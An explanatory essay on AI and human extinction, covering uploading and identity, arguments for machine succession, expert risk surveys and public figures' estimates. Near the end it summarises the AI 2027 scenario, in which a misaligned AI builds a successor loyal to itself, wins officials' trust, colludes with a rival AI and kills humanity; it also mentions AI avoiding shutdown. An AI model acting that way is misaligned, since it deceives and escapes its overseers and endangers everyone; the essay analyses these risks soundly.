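The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes at least six types of human extinction and applies three of them to AI. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction happens if the species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

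If genetically altered "posthumans" replaced us, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same is true if a machine built to make paperclips killed everyone, because the machine would survive as our successor. Torres also classes this case as normative extinction, since a successor that only makes paperclips lacks whatever makes the future worth having.

These three types describe what happens to the species and its successors, not to particular people. The number of *Homo sapiens* falls by one whether someone dies or destroys their brain to upload, but the person who uploads may survive.

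Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so humanity would continue by this definition. Bostrom could still call this an existential catastrophe. He uses that term for anything that ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. A paperclip maker that took over the universe would destroy that potential. So whether he should count a machine takeover as a catastrophe depends on what sort of future is desirable.

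### Would an upload be the same person?

Chalmers splits the question of whether people can survive uploading into whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

According to biological theories of consciousness, only living things can be conscious, while according to functionalist theories, anything with the right organisation can be. Chalmers favours functionalism and supports it with a thought experiment in which tiny devices replace a brain's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness suddenly vanished, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, the person would at some stage see in black and white, for example, while sincerely reporting full colour. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that the person would stay conscious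 throughout.

He also predicts that most people will stop doubting once they have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave normally. He is probably right, but their behaviour would not be evidence of consciousness, because a perfect replacement would behave the same way whether or not it was conscious. If the biological theories are true, humanity could cease to exist through uploading without anyone noticing.

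Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts with a man called Dave, whose brain a computer copies without harming it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. The argument continues:

1. If the original brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the process destroys it.
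3. So when uploading destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

An optimist can reject the second premise by saying that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the copying as fission, like a case in which the two halves of one brain go on working in separate bodies. Parfit held that the original person in such a case is not identical to either resulting person but has the relation to both that matters in survival. If so, Dave survives as two people when his brain is preserved and as one when it is destroyed.

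To argue that a person can survive gradual uploading, Chalmers imagines that an equivalent circuit replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that changing 1% of his brain turns him into someone else, so he remains the same person each month, and therefore at the end. If someone disagrees, the argument can be repeated with single neurons. To reject that version, they would have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, although neurons die every day without anyone worrying about it.

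The process could then take only hours, minutes or seconds. There seems to be no speed at which survival turns into death, so the optimist concludes that people can also survive instant uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one, we would naturally call it the same ship, but if they build a copy from scratch, the copy is another ship.

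The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one of them is wrong. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

The speed of uploading could therefore matter greatly for humanity as a whole. If the pessimists are right that instant uploading kills the original person, uploading everyone this way could kill eight billion people, even though their copies would believe they had survived.

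### Yale and the jumping person

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive uploading. According to Chalmers, they argue that objects do not get from one place to another without passing through the places in between, yet a man might be in Australia in a biological body at one moment and in the United States as an upload the next.

Chalmers argues that some things can move from one place to another without travelling between them. He imagines Yale University moving from Wethersfield to New Haven by decree. An electronic database can also move without making the journey.

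The example shows that something can be in two places in quick succession and still be a single object, but not that people are like universities. A university can move by decree because people agree to treat the new place as the university, but no decree could turn a copy of a dead man into the man. Chalmers suspects that the question about the ship is partly verbal and that the question about survival is deeper. But he notes that Corabi and Schneider mean their argument to work even if people are ordinary physical systems, so they need a reason to think that people obey stricter rules than other objects do.

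They make a similar objection to gradual uploading, because they think there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers thinks this is wrong, because the brain is first 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on, and a complete working mind exists the whole time.

Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a continuous stream of consciousness, it could continue one stream in two places. Chalmers replies that the uploaded part stays connected to the rest of the brain, so two copies both running the same brain would be parts of one system. If they ended up as two separate people, that would be another case of fission, which is just as puzzling without uploading.

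Chalmers also has some sympathy with the view that there are no deep facts about survival, only various connections between a person now and a person later, some of which people care about. If this is right, there would be no further fact about whether a world of uploads had avoided personal extinction. People who cared about their uploads as they now care about their future selves would have as much reason to be satisfied with uploading as with ordinary survival.

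### People who welcome machine successors

Some people who expect machines to replace humans think of the machines as heirs, and do not claim that anyone will survive inside them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this idea famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Torres quotes him predicting that a "tide of cultural change" will sweep humans aside and that their artificial offspring will take over. Moravec described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He was cheerful because he thought of the machines as children of human minds, which would inherit human culture without human genes. Most parents would be glad for their children to outlive them and do more than they did.

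In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted that people would split into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines he called artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. Cosmists think creating such minds matters more than the survival of one species on one planet. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings, although he expected the dispute to cause a war that would kill billions of people. Humans would be fighting one another in that war, so his death toll is not a prediction about how superintelligent machines would behave.

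Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, gave a talk called *AI Succession* at a conference in Shanghai in 2023. He said that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should be run.
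2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Many believers in the Singularity would accept all four claims, but these do not imply that humans will die out. A more powerful species does not always eliminate weaker ones. Humans have most of the power on Earth, and sparrows are still plentiful even though dodos are extinct. The four claims also do not show that succession would be good, since something can be inevitable and still be worth delaying, as people do when they pay doctors to delay old age.

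In a 2017 paper that Torres quotes, the philosopher Derek Shiller makes a moral case for replacing humans. He argues that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He concludes that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than humans, people should arrange humanity's extinction and leave the planet's resources to the creatures. Shiller calls the argument speculative. It depends on knowing that the creatures would be conscious and happy, and a mistake about that might be impossible to correct once humans were gone.

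The comparison with children has a similar weakness. A paperclip maker would also be a product of human culture and engineering, but Moravec would presumably not be proud of it. A machine descended from humans is a welcome successor only if it also carries on something worth preserving. People who look forward to machine successors therefore need somebody to get the machines' values right, just as people who want to stay alive do.

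### Extinction under another name?

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that people who welcome such successors favour human extinction, whatever they call it. Most people understand human extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. But someone who counts posthumans or digital minds as "human" can campaign against extinction while hoping that those minds will replace our species. Torres says that "I oppose human extinction" is therefore meaningless unless the speaker explains what they mean by it.

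The warning is useful, since two people could sign the same statement about extinction and want opposite futures. But Torres goes too far in suggesting that members of several overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, do not mean *Homo sapiens* when they talk about human extinction. *Human extinction*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, defines extinction as the destruction of all members of that species. Even Bostrom says only that changing into another species need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into, which is far from wanting just any machine to replace everyone.

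A different criticism is that machines could do everything humans do and still not be a continuation of humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends if uploads or AI systems replace people, even if the replacements make discoveries and enjoy their lives. To explain why bodies matter, she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to argue that it might make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

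This is a good explanation of why people may want humans to continue, and they can want it even if human survival has no objective value. But it is a weaker reason to deny that an upload belongs to humanity. If a woman's husband uploaded gradually over ten years and they still had the same arguments, she might feel more kinship with him than with most human beings.

### Does consent make a difference?

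If everyone on Earth freely decided not to have children, the result would be biological extinction, just as it would be if a machine had killed everyone, though their consent may affect whether that extinction is bad.

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what they call equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for instance because it causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, because there will be no more happiness, science or art. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick took a view like this when he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

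Torres, one of the harshest critics of machine succession, holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and so would have little reason to call succession bad if it were truly voluntary and nobody suffered. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick would object to a voluntary extinction that left the planet empty, but might accept one that left it full of happy machines. Equivalence theorists would therefore want safeguards mainly on how humans disappear, while further-loss theorists may care more about who replaces them.

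Goertzel wants enhancement, but he also wants people who refuse it to be able to continue unenhanced. The "Scary Idea" he attacked was about an *involuntary* end to the human race. If machines and enhanced people respected the choice to refuse, even a small minority could prevent biological extinction. Torres reports estimates that a viable population needs somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people. If one in every 200,000 of the eight billion people alive refused, that would provide 40,000, provided they could find one another and wanted children.

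The descendants of people who remained human would keep the right to do so only as long as far more powerful machines respected it. Goertzel's condition therefore does not remove the need for machines with acceptable values.

It is also hard to tell when consent is free. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably not object if the machine had used good arguments and no coercion. But people much less intelligent than the machine might be unable to tell a good argument from a persuasive bad one. The last generation might also suffer loneliness and despair, even if everyone before them had agreed to the plan.

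### Four outcomes compared

Each outcome in the table is assumed to happen to everyone and to be permanent. In voluntary succession, people stop having children and leave the world to machines that are not uploads. "Yes" means the outcome counts as extinction under that definition.

| Outcome | No biological humans remain | No present person or descendant survives | The human lineage ends | What humans value is lost |
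|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual merger, ending in a wholly artificial brain | Yes | Probably not | No | Disputed |
| Destructive uploading | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Voluntary succession | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Survival without power | No | No | No | Disputed |

**Gradual merger and personal survival.** The cell is marked "probably not" because a pessimist can answer the argument about Dave by saying that survival comes in degrees. On that view, Dave would survive almost completely from one month to the next, but hardly at all over the whole 100 months. Chalmers objects that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so this reasoning might show that everyone is slowly dying. This objection would not convince someone who thinks a person is essentially a living organism, because ordinary replacement still leaves a living organism and uploading does not.

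Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive destructive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Those who think identity depends on psychological continuity favoured survival over death by 67% to 22%, while those who think it depends on biology favoured death by 70% to 12%. The survey did not ask about uploading, but Chalmers expects biological theorists to reject survival even more firmly in that case, because an upload has no living brain.

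Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so our lineage would continue in whatever machines remain. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are stricter and, as Torres quotes them, count non-biological descendants as "human" only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. A society of conscious machines might meet that test, but an automated factory would not. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended in both cases.

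**The loss of value.** Every cell in this column is disputed, because people value different things and cannot be sure what machines would be like. If uploads were not conscious, a world of them might look like a thriving civilisation even though nobody in it felt anything. Torres reports that many transhumanists and effective altruists would consider such a world no better than one with no successors. If the uploads were conscious, someone who cares about thought, love and discovery could consider the change a success, while someone who cares about human bodies and births would not.

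The hardest case to classify is one in which people survive but lose power to machines. Finneron-Burns argues that humanity can end while people live on. Her examples are a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason and a world in which every life is wretched. If machines kept people in either condition, she would say humanity was extinct. If they instead kept people healthy, free in their private lives and able to write music and raise families, humanity could count as surviving by her definition, since people would still have reason, culture and flourishing.

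Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe, because it could cost humanity most of its potential. He could therefore regard a world of contented but powerless humans as a catastrophe, yet consider it a triumph if the last biological human had happily become something else. Someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to grow up and have children of their own could reasonably prefer the world where humans remain, even without power.

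## What do people who expect superintelligence say will happen to humanity?

Many people who expect superintelligence have said, in polls or in public, what they think it will do to humanity. Survey answers are most useful when respondents are asked to assume that human-level or superhuman AI exists and then say what happens next. Answers about the overall chance of extinction also depend on whether respondents think such AI will ever arrive.

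### Polls before 2024

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports an early poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. The respondents included people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by about 2040 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

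Müller and Bostrom then asked people to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to extremely good, 28% to good on balance, 17% to neutral, 13% to bad on balance and 18% to extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. People from the conference on artificial general intelligence, who were probably readier than most researchers to take powerful AI seriously, gave more to both extremes than the most-cited authors did. They gave 24% to the worst outcome, compared with 8% from the most-cited authors, and 28% to the best, compared with 20%.

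In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 68% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

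A year earlier, AI Impacts had asked about the intelligence explosion itself in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that an argument for one was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

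### The latest surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

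Researchers also estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That phrase comes from the 2023 version of the question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The change is smaller than the doubled median suggests, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

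The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

These are overall probabilities, but they limit what a respondent can consistently believe about the Singularity. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion and a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment from AI. Even if all of that 10% comes from futures with an explosion, the probability of disaster given an explosion is only 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. To think disaster more likely than not if the explosion happens, this researcher would need an overall figure above 25%. About a quarter of the respondents gave 25% or more. The rest could consistently expect disaster from an explosion only if they gave the explosion less than a 50% chance.

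The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a more direct question. It regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records in forecasting. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two conditions:

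| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid condition differs from the Singularity because machines could match the best humans without redesigning themselves, and a Singularity could begin after 2030. But this is close to the comparison that matters in the probability formula, between the risk with the Singularity and the risk without it. The median expert thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe of this kind five times as likely, but still gives a 90% chance of avoiding one. Any sudden extinction would kill more than a tenth of the population in five years, so the median expert's probability of sudden extinction should be at most 10%. This limit does not apply to a decline over several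 generations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll of the same panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nearly 58% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

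In a smaller poll, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 specifically about self-improving AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. Many respondents evidently see a major risk without expecting it to come true.

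### Who answers, and what they answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may care more than most about the dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version of the extinction question, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The new wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the choice of respondents can also matter, and people who go to a talk about existential risk are not typical.

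The bias could run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. Their employees know the newest systems best, but they also have money and careers at stake.

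Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing the question around extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound the method is. Wording clearly affects the answers, so the objection has some force. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. One cause cannot be more probable than all causes together, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what researchers think.

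People who name extinction as a possible outcome do not necessarily worry about it most. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

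The phrase about disempowerment most seriously limits what the answers show about extinction. Someone certain that machines will rule over billions of comfortable humans forever would have to answer 100%, even though they expect nobody to die. The two probabilities can differ widely, as Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show. Christiano, who considers an intelligence explosion very likely, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then. Since extinction would require everyone to die, his probability of extinction in that period can be no higher than 20%.

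### Do sceptics doubt the machines or the disaster?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were worried domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks they read, talked and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute published in 2024, reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

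They hardly differed about whether powerful AI would come. The institute defined it as AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. If one assumes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, their conditional probabilities are:

Worried: 0.20 / 0.88 = 0.227, or about 23%

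Sceptical: 0.0012 / 0.90 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Almost the whole gap therefore comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do. The sceptics thought killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's response. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction.

But they disagreed about the later stages of progress. The worriers' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics pointed out that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks might still require people. So a person can expect powerful AI without expecting the Singularity in its strict sense, in which superintelligence follows quickly. Sceptics who became convinced of a rapid takeoff might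 also become more worried, so their 0.13% estimate is probably lower than the one they would give if they expected the Singularity.

The time frame also explains part of the gap. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worriers 40%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worriers were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, like the one Carlsmith attached numbers to.

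Severin Field found a similar division in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of catastrophe from AI.) One cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

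This could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn about them, or that people who are already worried seek out the arguments. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study are better evidence on whether the arguments persuade. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's case well, but they barely changed their minds. Ignorance does not explain their lack of concern, though it may explain that of some researchers.

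Researchers who work on automating AI research disagree about the risks and timing of an intelligence explosion, and about whether recursive improvement is possible at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports these disagreements from interviews with 25 leading researchers.

### What six prominent people expect

Public figures are less representative than survey respondents, but they usually explain their views at greater length. All six people in this table expect machines to surpass humans.

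| Person | What they expect | Risk they have stated |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Humans merge with machines, and the Singularity comes in 2045 | Humanity has a better than even chance of getting through (2000) |
| Elon Musk | AI surpasses all humans combined by 2030 | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity (2024) |
| Sam Altman | Superintelligence becomes cheap and widely available | No figure; the worst case is the end for everyone (2023) |
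| Dario Amodei | AI brings decades of medical progress in a few years | 25% that things go very badly (2025) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI may soon be smarter than people | 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable (2026) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI built with anything like current methods escapes control | Everyone dies, as the most likely result (2023) |

The computer scientist Bill Joy reported in *Wired* in April 2000 that Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even" chance of survival. That could mean a risk of 5% or of 45%, and Kurzweil was thinking about nanotechnology and engineered viruses as well as AI. He added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

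At a conference in March 2024, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton about the odds, and that the likely good outcomes outweighed the bad. His figure is therefore not independent of Hinton's.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He called the change gentle because exponential progress looks smooth to the people living through it, even if it looks steep from a distance. The essay does not promise safety, and Altman wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first and then spread superintelligence widely, so that no person, company or country held too much of it.

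**Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The average expert expects slower progress, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but did not define the phrase, which could include a dictatorship or a war as well as extinction.

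Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him from September 2026 giving a 10% chance within a decade and admitting that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A 10% risk in every decade would come to about 27% over 30 years, which is above his earlier range, so he has either become more worried or never meant the numbers to be compared so closely.

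Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares both expect literal human extinction. Yudkowsky made this forecast in *Time* in March 2023, long after he had stopped expecting intelligence to make machines good. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares on "the last human drawing the last breath", which he considers the most likely outcome.

Of the six, only Yudkowsky has said he expects humanity to die out. The figures Musk, Amodei and Hinton have given are all well below 50%, and Kurzweil's words imply that his would be too. Altman has not said enough to show whether he expects it.

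The public debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

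Some AI insiders think extinction is at least as likely as not. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

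These numbers are hard to compare. Hubinger's is an overall probability for ten years. If he were certain that superintelligence would arrive in that time, his conditional probability would be just over 10%, but if he gave its arrival a 50% chance, his conditional probability could be 20% or more. Williams's figure depends on a condition that he may not expect to hold. If he gave regulation or a slowdown a 50% chance, and thought that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall probability would be 40%.

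### One forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, with a Chinese rival close behind. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is far better than people at research. The company then finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

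In the "race" ending, they keep going because they fear losing their lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. The successor makes itself useful, wins the government's trust, and reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. By 2030 it no longer needs people, and it kills them with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. They shut it down and build new systems that reason in language people can read, which makes deception easier to catch. These systems lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humans survive and become very rich, though a small group of people holds enormous power.

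Superintelligence arrives in both endings, so the five authors evidently do not think it entails extinction. The endings diverge when people decide whether to act on a warning while they still can. But the authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course of events, and then worked out what would have to change for humans to stay in control.

Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, has raised a practical objection to the extinction in the race ending of *AI 2027*. He told Scripps News that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. He said the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and the attempt would most likely fail. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a clever enough AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which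 experiments to run.

Xing's point is a good reason to doubt that anything like present-day AI could wipe out humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, because a superintelligence would by definition be good at getting long sequences of steps right. Still, a pathogen that killed most people could leave survivors in remote places, so the scenario also requires machines to hunt them down.

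### Is the Singularity a religious vision?

The science journalist John Horgan thinks that expectations like these come more from longing than from evidence. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He repeated the joke that it is a rapture for nerds and thought it reflected a yearning for transcendence. He also thought it was an escape from poverty, disease, climate change and other problems that scientists and engineers should be solving.

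Kurzweil rejects the comparison. He says his predictions come from data, which show that computing power has grown exponentially for a very long time. In his view, critics find his conclusions absurd because people intuitively expect progress to be linear.

This is a fair answer about the growth of computing but a weaker one about the rest of the vision, because no trend in computer chips shows that people will survive uploading or that machines will share human values. Horgan's account of why people believe in the Singularity doesn't show that they are wrong, since people also long for cures for cancer, and some of those cures work.

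Horgan was writing about people who hope to live forever. His charge fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because few people hope for human extinction, though religions have prophesied destruction as well as salvation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different comparison with religion that does apply to them. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become religious arguments, and that people need to be able to prove or disprove them.

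People can test some of the claims behind a forecast of human extinction, though nobody could confirm the forecast itself afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worriers said they would be less worried if, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation had not found AI with dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would be more worried if it had. The institute expected its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, so most of their disagreement will probably remain after the test.
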